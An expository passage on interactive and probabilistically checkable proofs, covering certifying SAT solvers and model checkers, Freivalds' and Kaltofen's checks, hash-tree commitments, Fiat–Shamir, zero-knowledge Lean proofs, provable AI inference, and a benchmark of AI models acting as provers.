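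They also compared blic with PGBDDQ, which uses diagrams too but writes out an ordinary certificate, on formulas about a game of placing dominoes. These are the results for the true formulas at three sizes of the game:

| Size | Data sent by blic | PGBDDQ certificate | Checking time, blic | Checking time, PGBDDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 MiB | 8.5 MiB | 0.01 s | 3.8 s |
| 20 | 11.6 MiB | 199 MiB | 0.07 s | 80 s |
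| 40 | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB | 0.95 s | 5,141 s |

The difference is partly because PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python and its certificates are stored as text. But the gap widens as the game grows, which a slower programming language alone wouldn't explain. The advantage was smaller or disappeared for formulas with many variables and very small diagrams, because the verifier's work depends on the number of variables and the solver has little work to save.

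### An arithmetic for resolution

Most modern SAT solvers are closer to resolution and don't use decision diagrams, so Czerner and colleagues looked for a protocol that follows a resolution-based algorithm. They chose a simplified version of the Davis–Putnam procedure from 1960, which eliminates one variable at a time. To eliminate *x*, it combines every clause containing *x* with every clause containing "not *x*", and then deletes the clauses it started from. If the empty clause remains at the end, the formula is unsatisfiable.

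The number of clauses may grow exponentially along the way, so the verifier can't follow these steps on the formulas themselves. It needs to follow them on polynomials, which the usual arithmetisation doesn't allow. The researchers found one that does. It represents "true" by 0 and "false" by 1, turns "and" into addition and "or" into multiplication, and replaces *x* by 1 − *x* and "not *x*" by *x*³.

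To see why the cube helps, take a clause "*x* or *a*", a clause "not *x* or *b*", and some other clauses that don't contain *x*. If *A*, *B* and *C* are the polynomials for *a*, *b* and the other clauses, the whole formula becomes

$$(1-x)A + x^3B + C = Bx^3 - Ax + (A + C).$$

Resolution should produce "*a* or *b*" together with the other clauses, which is *AB* + *C*. The verifier can calculate this from the three coefficients by subtracting *A* from the last one to get *C*, then adding *AB*. If "not *x*" were represented simply as *x*, the polynomial would be (*B* − *A*)*x* + (*A* + *C*), and its two coefficients wouldn't determine *AB* + *C*.

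During the protocol, all variables other than *x* have random values, so the prover sends only a few numbers, even when those numbers summarise billions of clauses. The verifier starts from the final formula and works back to the original one, which it can evaluate itself.

The team's program, icdp, solved 79 of 108 unsatisfiable formulas within 20 minutes each. The formulas came from families that are difficult for many solvers, including the pigeonhole formulas. Answering the verifier's questions slowed the prover by a nearly constant factor. Checking all 79 results took about four orders of magnitude less time than checking ordinary resolution proofs from the same procedure. The verifier is about 100 lines of code, which makes it easier to inspect than a full solver.

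The prover still has to carry out the whole resolution proof, which is exponentially long for the pigeonhole formulas. It also stores all the intermediate formulas, because the verifier checks them in reverse order. More importantly, modern solvers are several orders of magnitude faster than Davis–Putnam, so Czerner and colleagues say their results have no practical use for SAT solving yet. Nobody has found a similar protocol for conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind most modern SAT solvers. The protocol therefore couldn't have replaced the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples.

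### Questioning a model checker

A model checker decides whether a system, such as a chip design, has a certain property in every state it can reach, for example that every request eventually gets an answer. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) extended the method based on decision diagrams to a model checker, also called iSMC.

Their solver first sends the verifier a trace of its computation, which lists each operation on decision diagrams and the result of each comparison that determined what the solver did next. For example, the trace might record that two sets of states were equal and that a loop therefore stopped after two rounds. The verifier turns the trace into a circuit and questions the prover about the polynomials at its gates, without executing the operations itself. Since a single operation may involve an enormous diagram, the computation can take exponentially longer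 than reading the trace.

On 53 problems from a 2025 hardware verification competition that iSMC could solve within 15 minutes, solving and certifying together took twice as long on average as solving alone. The verifier took at most 3.6 seconds and was on average 33 times faster than the prover, but on a few problems with long traces and small diagrams, the verifier took almost as long as the prover. The soundness error was at most about one in four million.

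The solver itself was on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that doesn't certify its results. One reason is that iSMC doesn't yet support an operation that speeds up many such computations, because nobody knows how to certify it directly. Existing certifying model checkers produce ordinary certificates, which can be exponentially long in the worst case. Czerner and colleagues cite avoiding such certificates as their protocol's theoretical advantage, but they compare its speed with NuSMV's.

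They also developed a version that saves memory by asking the questions in the order the solver did its work, so the solver can discard each diagram once it no longer needs it. But a prover may learn the verifier's random numbers before sending the polynomials they are meant to test, so this version is sound only if the prover forgets each question after answering it. That assumption might be reasonable for a fixed program whose code the verifier can inspect, but it would be a poor one for an AI model that can see the earlier part of the conversation.

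### Checking a matrix product

For some computations, the prover doesn't have to do any extra work. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product of two matrices without multiplying them. Suppose a prover claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The verifier chooses a random vector, with entries from 0 to 100, say (4, 7). It multiplies the second matrix by this vector and gets (62, 84), then multiplies the first matrix by the result and gets (230, 522). If the claim were true, multiplying the right-hand matrix by (4, 7) would give the same answer. It gives (230, 529), so the claim is false. (The last entry should be 50.)

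The verifier would have missed this error only if the second entry of its vector had been 0, which has a probability of 1 in 101. For any wrong product, the probability of a miss is at most 1 in 101. The verifier misses a wrong row only if the errors in that row cancel exactly when multiplied by the vector. Once it has chosen every entry of the vector except one that multiplies an error, at most one value of that last entry makes the errors cancel. Choosing entries from a larger range or repeating the check lowers the probability further.

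The check on a claimed product of two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 3*n*² multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes *n*³. If *n* is 10,000, the check takes about 300 million multiplications and the schoolbook method takes a trillion. The check works however the prover found the product, so an AI model could use a new and untested method.

### Kaltofen's proposal for AI solvers

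In *Proof-of-work protocols for AI-generated solutions in mathematics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, Kaltofen proposes that AI systems attach this kind of evidence to the results of very large computations. "Proof of work" here means proof that the output is correct. The protocols were designed to catch a cheating prover, but the verifier also catches an honest AI model's mistakes because they produce the same kind of false output.

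His example is the determinant of a large matrix *A* with whole-number entries. The protocol relies on the *characteristic polynomial* of a matrix *B*, which is det(*λI* − *B*), where *I* is the identity matrix. At *λ* = 0, it equals the determinant of *B*, apart from a possible change of sign. The protocol can be followed on

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is −2.

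1. The prover sends the determinant, −2. Only then does the verifier choose a random prime, say 101, and both do the remaining arithmetic modulo this prime.
2. The prover multiplies *A* by a simple matrix whose determinant is easy to calculate. It can choose this matrix so that the polynomials in the next step have no common factor. Here it uses a matrix with determinant 1, and gets

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1+2\\3&-3+4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

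3. The prover sends the characteristic polynomial of *B*, which is *λ*² − 2*λ* − 2. It also sends that of the smaller matrix left after deleting the last row and column of *B*, which is *λ* − 1. The verifier checks that the two have no common factor.
4. The verifier picks a random number, say 5. The prover solves the linear equations (5*I* − *B*)*w* = (0, 1) and sends the solution *w* = (70, 78).
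5. The verifier substitutes *w* into the equations, which takes one multiplication of a matrix by a vector. It then checks that the last entry of *w* equals the smaller polynomial divided by the larger one at 5. This is 4/13, which is indeed 78 modulo 101. Finally, it sets *λ* = 0 in the larger polynomial and gets −2, the claimed determinant.

The check in step 5 works because, by Cramer's rule, the last entry of the true solution is the quotient of the two true characteristic polynomials. A prover that claimed a determinant of 3 could send *λ*² − 2*λ* + 3 as the larger polynomial. At 5 the quotient would be 4/18, which doesn't match the solution of the equations. Two different fractions of polynomials agree at only a few points, so checking at a random number almost always exposes the lie. Because the polynomials have no common factor, the prover also can't disguise the true fraction by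 multiplying its top and bottom by the same factor.

A wrong determinant in the first message gets through only if the random prime divides the difference between the claimed and true values, which is unlikely because a given difference has few large prime factors.

For an *n* × *n* matrix with entries of fixed size, the proof has about *n* bits and the check takes about *n*² steps, up to logarithmic factors, so checking is not much slower than reading the matrix. If *n* is 100,000, the matrix has ten billion entries, while the two polynomials and *w* contain about 300,000 numbers, or 2.4 megabytes if each takes eight bytes. The schoolbook method of computing the determinant would take hundreds of trillions of steps. The prover also has to find both characteristic polynomials and solve the equations, whereas Freivalds' check requires no extra work from the prover.

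Kaltofen wants a verifier to be able to check the result later, without access to the AI system. The prover could get its random numbers from a hash function, using the Fiat–Shamir transformation. Alternatively, a cloud server could store each part of the proof, record the time and only then release the next random bits. The verifier would later check the time stamps to make sure the prover didn't see the bits too early. The verifier would have to trust the server, but the server could also support other protocols, including Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's.

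Kaltofen and two colleagues had earlier found a determinant certificate that needs no interaction. It has about *n*² bits because it contains the intermediate results of a particular algorithm, and the verifier applies Freivalds' check to each matrix product. To produce this certificate, an AI system would have to follow that algorithm, choosing only how to multiply matrices, whereas the interactive protocol doesn't prescribe how the prover computes anything. This is still a proposal, and the abstract reports no tests with an AI model.

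### Which mathematics this suits

These protocols are most useful when a proof depends on a large but finite computation, such as an exhaustive search, an exact count or a determinant. The theorem about Pythagorean triples concerns all positive whole numbers, but it follows from a finite fact about the numbers up to 7,825. A prover that has done the computation behind such a fact can establish the result with a protocol that suits its method, if one exists.

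Some proofs apply the same calculation to many separate cases. *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (2016) gives a protocol for checking such calculations when they can be written as circuits that compute polynomials of low degree. The prover sends a single message, and the verifier uses randomness to check it. For a circuit of size *s* evaluated on *k* cases, the message length and the checking time are both roughly *s* + *k*, while evaluating every case takes about *s* · *k* steps. With a million cases and a circuit of a million gates, checking takes about two million steps and evaluating every case takes about a trillion, ignoring logarithmic factors.

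Another possible use is checking proofs of inequalities. Writing a polynomial as a sum of squares proves that it is never negative. The squares can be very large expressions, but Kaltofen mentions an earlier protocol that verifies such a proof without fully computing their sum.

The Riemann Hypothesis is different because nobody knows a feasible computation that would settle it. The hard part is finding an argument, and an interactive protocol wouldn't make that easier.

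Even when a theorem can be reduced to a computation, someone has to prove that the reduction is correct. A proof assistant such as Lean can check that proof. If an AI model translates a question about graphs into the wrong formula, the verifier can correctly accept the number of satisfying assignments, but that number won't answer the question.

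## Can a long proof be checked without reading all of it?

Reading a few random lines of a long formal proof hardly helps a verifier check it, because one false line is enough to invalidate a proof. If a proof has a billion lines and exactly one is false, a verifier that reads 1,000 random lines has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. The prover therefore has to rewrite the proof first, in a form where one false step causes errors almost everywhere.

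Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, showed how to check any formal proof without reading all of it. They had in mind proofs that no single person could check, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which they put at 15,000 pages. They were also thinking of ordinary computing, where one reliable PC could use their method to monitor "a herd of supercomputers" running unreliable software on untested hardware.

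### Spreading one false step over the whole text

Take a tiny "proof" that doubling 1 three times gives 8. It lists the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, and each number must be twice the one before. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 3 has these values at 0, 1, 2 and 3:

$$f(X) = 1 + X + \frac{X(X-1)}{2} + \frac{X(X-1)(X-2)}{6}.$$

The arithmetic is again modulo 101. Instead of four numbers, the prover writes down all 101 values of *f*, from *f*(0) to *f*(100). After *f*(3) = 8 come *f*(4) = 15, *f*(5) = 26 and *f*(6) = 42, so the numbers stop doubling. But the doubling rule is still present in the equation

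$$f(X+1) - 2f(X) = c\,X(X-1)(X-2).$$

The right-hand side is zero at 0, 1 and 2, the three places where the rule has to hold. The prover also writes down the constant *c*, which is −1/6, or 84 modulo 101. To check the proof, the verifier picks a random *X*, say 5. It reads 26 and 42, so the left-hand side is 42 − 52 = −10. The right-hand side is 84 · 60 = 5,040, which is also −10 modulo 101.

Suppose the prover claims that the answer is 9 and encodes 1, 2, 4, 9. Only the last step is false, but the new polynomial differs from the correct one at 98 of the 101 places. At *X* = 2, the left-hand side of the equation is now 1 and the right-hand side is 0, whatever *c* is. The two sides are therefore different polynomials of degree at most 3, so they agree at no more than three places. A single random check detects the false step with probability at least 98/101, or about 97%.

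A cheating prover might not write down the values of a polynomial, though. It could take the honest table and change only *f*(3) from 8 to 9, and a random check would probably miss the change. So the verifier also tests whether the table is close to some polynomial of degree 3. Any four values determine such a polynomial, so the verifier reads five random entries and checks that the fifth lies on the polynomial through the other four.

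It also avoids reading the important entry *f*(3) directly, and works it out from other entries instead. For example, every polynomial of degree at most 3 satisfies

$$f(3) = 4f(4) - 6f(5) + 4f(6) - f(7).$$

With *f*(7) = 64, this gives 60 − 156 + 168 − 64 = 8, so the verifier rejects the claim that the answer is 9. A real verifier would pick entries at random so the prover can't know which ones to falsify. Babai and colleagues point out that an accepted text may still contain a few errors, but anyone can correct each digit this way and recover a correct proof.

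A longer proof needs a different layout. A polynomial in one variable that passes through a million values may have degree 999,999, and this test would have to read a million entries. Babai and colleagues instead use polynomials in several variables. A million values fit into a six-dimensional grid with ten places along each side, and a polynomial of degree at most 9 in each variable can match them all. Along any straight line, this polynomial has degree at most 54, so the verifier can test a line by reading 56 entries.

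To handle any formal proof, they first turn it into a colouring of a standard network. Neighbouring points may only have certain combinations of colours, and an error in the proof shows up as a forbidden combination. They then express the rules about colours as conditions on polynomials. For a proof of length *N* and any constant ε > 0, the encoded proof and the checking time are at most about

$$N^{1+\varepsilon} \quad\text{and}\quad (\log N)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

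A smaller ε gives a shorter encoded proof but a slower check. The logarithm greatly reduces the numbers involved here, since even the number of particles in the visible universe has a logarithm below 300.

The theorem must also be written in an error-correcting code. Otherwise the prover could supply a correct proof of a slightly different theorem, and a verifier that reads only a few places wouldn't notice the difference. If the theorem is short, the verifier can read and encode it without help. But Babai and colleagues expect a self-contained statement to be long, because it has to include all the definitions and axioms it uses.

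### The PCP theorem

A *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP) is a proof in a redundant form like this one, so that reading a few random places exposes an error with high probability. In the method of Babai and colleagues, the number of places still grows slowly with the length of the proof. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra reduced it further, and Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy then reduced it to a constant. Their result, the PCP theorem, states that

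$$\mathrm{NP} = \mathrm{PCP}[O(\log n),\, O(1)].$$

This means that every problem in NP has a verifier that tosses at most a constant times log *n* coins and reads a fixed number of bits of the proof. If the claim is true, there is a proof that the verifier always accepts. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects every proof with probability at least ½. The claim "*S* has a proof of at most *n* symbols" is in NP, so the theorem covers formal proofs in general.

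Suppose the verifier reads 20 bits each time. After 100 repetitions, it will have read 2,000 bits, and the soundness error will be at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, regardless of the original proof's length.

A small code made of parities shows how a fixed number of bits can be enough. A parity records whether a sum is odd (1) or even (0). Consider three equations in which every variable is 0 or 1 and only parities count:

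$$x_1 + x_2 = 1, \qquad x_2 + x_3 = 1, \qquad x_1 + x_3 = 1.$$

They have no solution, because adding all three gives 0 = 1. A dishonest prover might propose *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0, *x*₃ = 1, which violates only the last equation. With a million equations, a verifier that picked one at random could easily miss the one that fails.

Instead, the prover writes a table of the parity of every possible selection of the variables, which takes eight bits here. The verifier tosses a coin for each equation to decide whether to include it, then adds the chosen equations. If it picks the first and the last, it gets *x*₂ + *x*₃ = 0, looks up the parity of *x*₂ + *x*₃ in the table, finds 1, and rejects. If an assignment violates at least one equation, the combined equation fails exactly half the time, however many equations there are.

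The verifier must also check that the table consists of parities. It picks two random selections of variables and combines them, leaving out any variable that occurs in both. It then reads the table entries for the two selections and their combination, which takes three bits, and checks that they add up to an even number. It can work out the parity it needs from two other random entries, which brings the total to five bits.

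Linear equations like these are easy to solve without a prover. Solving quadratic equations is NP-complete, and a second table, for parities of products, lets the verifier check them in a similar way. But the tables are exponentially long. The proof of the PCP theorem therefore uses polynomials for the long text, which leaves the verifier with a small computation about the entries it would have read. It then uses parities to check that computation, which is small enough to keep the exponentially long tables manageable.

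### Committing to a proof with a hash tree

A PCP works only if the text is fixed before the verifier picks its questions. Sending the whole text would defeat the purpose, since it is longer than the original proof. If the prover keeps the text and the verifier asks about it, a dishonest prover could make up each answer to suit the questions.

Joe Kilian solved this in 1992 with a cryptographic *hash function*, which turns data of any size into a short string, often 32 bytes long. Different inputs can have the same hash, but for a good hash function nobody knows a feasible way to find two that do. The prover arranges the hashes in a tree. For a text with four blocks *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the top of the tree, or *root*, is

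$$\text{root} = H\big(H(a,b),\, H(c,d)\big).$$

The protocol then works as follows.

1. The verifier chooses the hash function.
2. The prover encodes its proof as a PCP, builds the tree and sends the root.
3. The verifier tosses its coins and asks for the blocks it wants to read.
4. The prover sends those blocks, together with the hashes that link each one to the root. For block *c*, it sends *c*, *d* and *H*(*a*, *b*).
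5. The verifier recomputes the root from these values. If it matches, the verifier applies the PCP test to the blocks.

To change block *c* after seeing the questions, the prover would have to find different data that leads to the same root.

Opening a block takes little data even when the text is huge. The 61.6-gigabyte export of the Riemann Hypothesis proof would fill about two billion 32-byte blocks, and a tree over them has 31 levels, so each opening takes 31 hashes, or about a kilobyte. The encoded proof would be longer, but if it were a thousand times as long, each opening would need only ten more hashes. A thousand openings would then total about 1.3 megabytes.

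Kilian's protocol has a weaker kind of soundness, because a prover with unlimited computing power could find two inputs with the same hash and change any block. The protocol is therefore an *interactive argument*, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power. For a good 32-byte hash, the best known general attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, far beyond any real computer. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum point out that Kilian's result needs a computational assumption, which their own protocol for circuits doesn't need.

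A PCP saves the verifier from reading a 2-petabyte proof, but the honest prover still has to find the whole proof, encode it and hash it. This makes the prover process even more data than it would without the PCP.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with hashes

In Kilian's protocol, the verifier only has to produce random numbers that the prover couldn't predict, and it doesn't need to keep anything secret. The *Fiat–Shamir transformation*, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986, gets these numbers from a hash function. The prover hashes the claim and the root of its tree, and the result determines which blocks it must open. The prover can then write everything into one file, which anyone can check later by computing the same hashes.

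Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* used this approach to give every computation a short certificate of correctness. The approach also covers coNP-complete claims, such as that a formula has no satisfying assignment. So the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples could, in principle, have a certificate small enough to e-mail.

Micali's proofs give a weaker guarantee than NP certificates, which exist only for true claims. For example, a factor other than 1 and the number itself certifies that a number is composite, and a prime has no such factor. Micali's verifier may well accept some strings for false claims, but the system is secure because those strings are hard to find. This is why the result doesn't contradict the theorem that the hardest problems in NEXP have no short certificates.

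The transformation also gives a cheating prover unlimited attempts. In a live exchange the verifier notices each failure, but a prover working alone can discard its failures and publish the first success. In the sumcheck for a formula with 100 variables, with a 61-bit field and polynomials of degree 3, a live verifier would accept a false count with a probability of at most one in 7.7 quadrillion. A prover that computes the hashes itself can try one false polynomial after another until the hash is one of the few numbers at which the false polynomial agrees with the true one. Each attempt succeeds with a probability of up to 3/2⁶¹, so the prover would need about 7.7 × 10¹⁷ attempts. A thousand computers that each made a billion attempts per second would need about nine days.

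A larger field fixes this. *Sable* draws the random numbers for its sumchecks from a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements and states a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ per round. That figure includes a small hash puzzle that slows repeated attempts.

A more basic worry is that a hash function may not be a good enough substitute for random questions. Micali's security proof treats the hash as a *random oracle*, an imaginary black box that gives a fresh random answer to every new input. A real hash function is a short public program that the prover can study in advance. Kaltofen, who recommends Fiat–Shamir for AI provers, warns that repeated use can lead to insecurity. He cites a 2003 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai, who constructed protocols that are sound with a live verifier but become unsound under Fiat–Shamir, whichever hash function one uses.

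Those protocols were artificial, and for two decades many cryptographers regarded the problem as mostly theoretical. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to prove false statements with a standard protocol used in practice. Their attack needs a computation designed with the hash function in mind, so it doesn't break every system that uses Fiat–Shamir. But it gives a verifier good reason to insist on a well-known program, such as an established proof checker, rather than one the prover wrote for the occasion.

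### Zero knowledge, and proofs that stay secret

The best-known descendants of Micali's construction are *SNARKs*, short for "succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". According to *zkLLMPoT*, "succinct" means that the proof's size and checking time grow more slowly than the computation. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must have the underlying data, such as a formal proof, and not just show that it exists.

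Many SNARKs are also *zero-knowledge*, which means that the verifier learns nothing from them except that the claim is true. To make this precise, cryptographers require that the verifier could have produced a convincing imitation of the exchange without the prover's help. The protocol for non-isomorphic graphs is a simple example. When the claim is true, the prover only tells the verifier which graph it started from, and the verifier knows that already. (A verifier that breaks the rules could learn more, by sending a graph of unknown origin.)

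Mathematicians usually want to see a proof, but there can be good reason to hide a proof that secret software is safe, since it may reveal how the software works. In 2022 Ning Luo and colleagues described a way to prove in zero knowledge that a formula is unsatisfiable. The prover takes an ordinary resolution proof and represents its clauses as low-degree polynomials, so that the verifier can check the steps with algebra without seeing them. The verifier learns only the dimensions of the proof. Luo's team tested the protocol on formulas about Linux drivers and Intel cryptography code, among others. In *ZKSMT*, Luick, Kolesar and colleagues extended the approach to the kind of formulas many program checkers use, which combine propositional logic with other theories. Zero knowledge doesn't automatically make a proof succinct, and in the 2022 protocol the verifier's work still grows with the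 length of the resolution proof.

zkPi, by Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh of Stanford University, produces zero-knowledge SNARKs for Lean theorems. They presented it in 2024, and it later won a paper prize from the US National Security Agency, according to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*. With a limit of 4.5 minutes per theorem, it handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in Mathlib. The prover works with a hand-built circuit for part of Lean's logic, and the circuit lacks some features that real Lean proofs use, including quotient types.

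Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, a report for a course at MIT, tried to cover all of Lean. They ran nanoda, one of the independent Lean kernels, inside a *zkVM*, a simulated computer that produces a proof that it ran a program correctly. This is macroLean. They also wrote a checker for a much smaller language of their own, microLean. These are their results for the theorem that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*:

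| Method | Time to produce | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, without cryptography | – | 2.6 ms | 61 KB |
| microLean, zero-knowledge | 67 s | 576 ms | 3.5 MB |
| macroLean, not zero-knowledge | 120 s | 135 ms | 5.62 MB |
| macroLean, zero-knowledge | 957 s | 276 ms | 4.05 KB |

For such a short theorem, running Lean directly is about 100 times faster than checking the zero-knowledge proof. But the size and checking time of the zero-knowledge proof were nearly the same for all three theorems tested, so they would probably change little for a much longer one. Checking the zero-knowledge proof would then be much faster than running Lean, if it were feasible to produce the proof.

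For now, the obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. Even without zero knowledge, producing the macroLean proofs took between 10,000 and 46,000 times as long as checking the theorems in Lean. At that ratio, the 37 hours of processor time that nanoda spent on the Riemann Hypothesis would become 40 to 200 years. This estimate is crude because it extrapolates from three tiny theorems on one machine, and GPUs or many machines in parallel would help. Wang and colleagues found no obstacle to larger theorems in macroLean other than its slowness.

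A bug in the checking program can also let a false claim pass. Wang and colleagues report that Google recently used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, without revealing the algorithm. The security company Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's code and used them to produce a valid proof that it knew an even better algorithm, which it didn't have. The cryptography worked as intended, but it guaranteed only that the faulty program had accepted something.

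### What it costs to prove an AI model's computation

The same techniques can show that a particular AI model produced a particular reply. Anthropic published a prototype of this, called FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The provider then attaches a zero-knowledge SNARK to a reply, and the user can check that the reply didn't come from a cheaper model or from someone who had tampered with the server.

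Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the results for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The table compares them with Sable's results for Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Length of text | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
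| Size of proof | 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB |
| Checking time, one thread | 21 s | 19 s |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | No |

The two projects used different GPUs and measured the overhead against different software, so the ratios are not directly comparable. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Progress has still been fast. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

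FlashProve doesn't yet cover the way companies normally run their models. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, and it proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely next token. According to Sable's developers, each FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that this whole-number version isn't the model that users talk to. Small rounding differences can change the text, and then an honest provider couldn't produce a proof of its reply.

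Song proposes committing to the real computation and checking random pieces of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also commit to a computation with a hash tree and open random parts. Sampling takes much less computation, but it mainly catches cheating that affects much of the work. With Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Sampling might be enough to detect that a provider used a cheaper model, but it would be useless for a mathematical proof, where a single false step matters.

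Even a perfect proof of this kind only shows which model wrote a reply. If the model claimed that 437,669 is prime, FlashProve could prove that the model wrote this, even though the number is 541 × 809. To give someone a short proof of a theorem, the prover has to prove that a *proof checker* accepted a formal proof, as macroLean does. Then it doesn't matter which model wrote the formal proof or how much computation it took to find.

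### Two provers that can't communicate

Kilian used cryptography to stop a prover from adapting its answers to the questions. A second prover can prevent this without cryptography. The verifier asks one prover all its questions, then asks the other prover one of them, chosen at random. The second prover doesn't know what else the verifier asked, so it can't reliably match the first prover's answers if they depend on the whole list of questions.

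Babai and colleagues suggest running a separate copy of the first prover's program as the second prover. If the verifier asks 20 questions and an answer differs from what the copy would say, the verifier has at least a 1/20 chance of noticing. Over 500 independent runs, the chance of missing such a difference every time is less than one in 100 billion. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand and may even be identical, as long as they can't exchange messages once the questions begin. So two copies of one AI model would do, but somebody would have to make sure they are isolated.

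The encoded proof then never has to exist on paper. The provers only have to answer questions about it as if it did. This is how the 1990 theorem of Babai, Fortnow and Lund,

$$\mathrm{MIP} = \mathrm{NEXP},$$

reaches exponentially long proofs. MIP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with several provers, and two are enough. For the claim "*S* has a proof of at most 10¹⁰⁰ symbols", the verifier's running time is polynomial in the length of *S* and the 101 digits of the bound, and it can name any place in the encoded proof with a few hundred digits. The provers have a much harder task. An entry in the encoded proof may depend on all 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, so a real computer could only answer if the proof were so regular that a program could work out each entry without writing out the rest.

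In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen removed the bound on length altogether. In their setting the two provers share *entangled* quantum particles. Entanglement doesn't let them send messages, but it lets them give answers that are correlated in ways that ordinary provers can't match. This might seem to help only dishonest provers. But the verifier can use it too, by testing the correlations and in effect making the provers generate long random questions for each other, which it then doesn't have to write out. The theorem is

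$$\mathrm{MIP}^* = \mathrm{RE}.$$

RE is the class of problems for which a program can eventually confirm every "yes" answer but may run forever when the answer is "no". Deciding whether *S* has a proof is such a problem, because a program can go through all possible proofs in order of length. A polynomial-time verifier could therefore confirm that *S* has a proof even if the shortest one is longer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, or longer than any bound computable from *S*. The honest provers would need an unlimited supply of entangled particles and unlimited computing power to find that proof, so no AI model could take their place. The theorem also doesn't extend to confirming that *S* has no proof, because that problem is not in RE.

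## Can AI models carry out the prover's part?

An AI model acting as prover has to find the answer, turn it into the messages the protocol requires, and reply correctly to random questions it couldn't prepare for. One wrong coefficient in one round is enough to make the verifier reject a true claim. Merlin-Bench, a benchmark built by Shu and colleagues, uses 100 test cases to measure how often AI models succeed at all three tasks.

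### Three tiers of tasks

The 100 cases come from 15 families of problems. In 36 cases the model sends one certificate, such as a truth assignment or a route through a network, and the verifier checks it without randomness. Another 40 cases require a protocol with several messages. In the remaining 24, the model writes a Lean proof, a DRAT proof or a program with annotations for Dafny, a tool that checks whether software meets its specification.

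The verifier is always a program. These are the six multi-round families:

| Family | What the model has to prove | Soundness error below |
|---|---|---|
| Graph non-isomorphism | No relabelling turns one graph into the other | 2⁻²³ |
| Sumcheck | A weighted sum over all truth assignments has a certain value | 2⁻⁵⁰ |
| Circuit evaluation | A layered arithmetic circuit has a certain output | 2⁻⁴⁹ |
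| Image size | A Boolean circuit has many different outputs | 2⁻²³ |
| Quantified formulas | A formula with "for some" and "for every" is true | 2⁻⁴⁹ |
| Hamiltonicity | A graph has a cycle that visits every vertex exactly once | 2⁻²³ |

Five of these protocols always accept a prover that follows the rules. The image-size protocol uses random hashing and may reject such a prover by chance, but with probability below 10⁻¹⁰. When a model fails, the failure is therefore almost certainly due to the model rather than to chance.

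Each model works inside an agent program that lets it write and run code. It gets a folder with the problem, the rules of the protocol and a small client program for sending messages to the verifier. It has ten minutes, including the time it takes to read the instructions. A rejection ends the attempt. To count as a success, a run must also pass a separate audit of the messages and stay within the limits on time and tools.

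### A sum with 2³⁸⁴ terms

One of the sumcheck cases has 384 true-or-false variables and 768 small tables. Each table gives a number for every setting of two of the variables. An assignment sets all 384 variables, and its weight is the product of the matching entries, one from each table. The model has to prove what the weights of all 2³⁸⁴ assignments add up to. There are too many to add one by one, but the tables have a hidden property that makes the total easy to compute.

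A version with three variables and two tables shows how this works:

| | *y* = 0 | *y* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0 | 2 | 4 |
| *x* = 1 | 3 | 6 |

| | *z* = 0 | *z* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *y* = 0 | 5 | 2 |
| *y* = 1 | 15 | 6 |

In each table, one row is a multiple of the other. The first table is therefore a product of a number that depends only on *x* (2 or 3) and a number that depends only on *y* (1 or 2). The second is a product of a number for *y* (1 or 3) and a number for *z* (5 or 2). So the sum over all eight assignments splits into three short sums:

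$$(2+3)\,(1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 3)\,(5+2) = 5\cdot 7\cdot 7 = 245.$$

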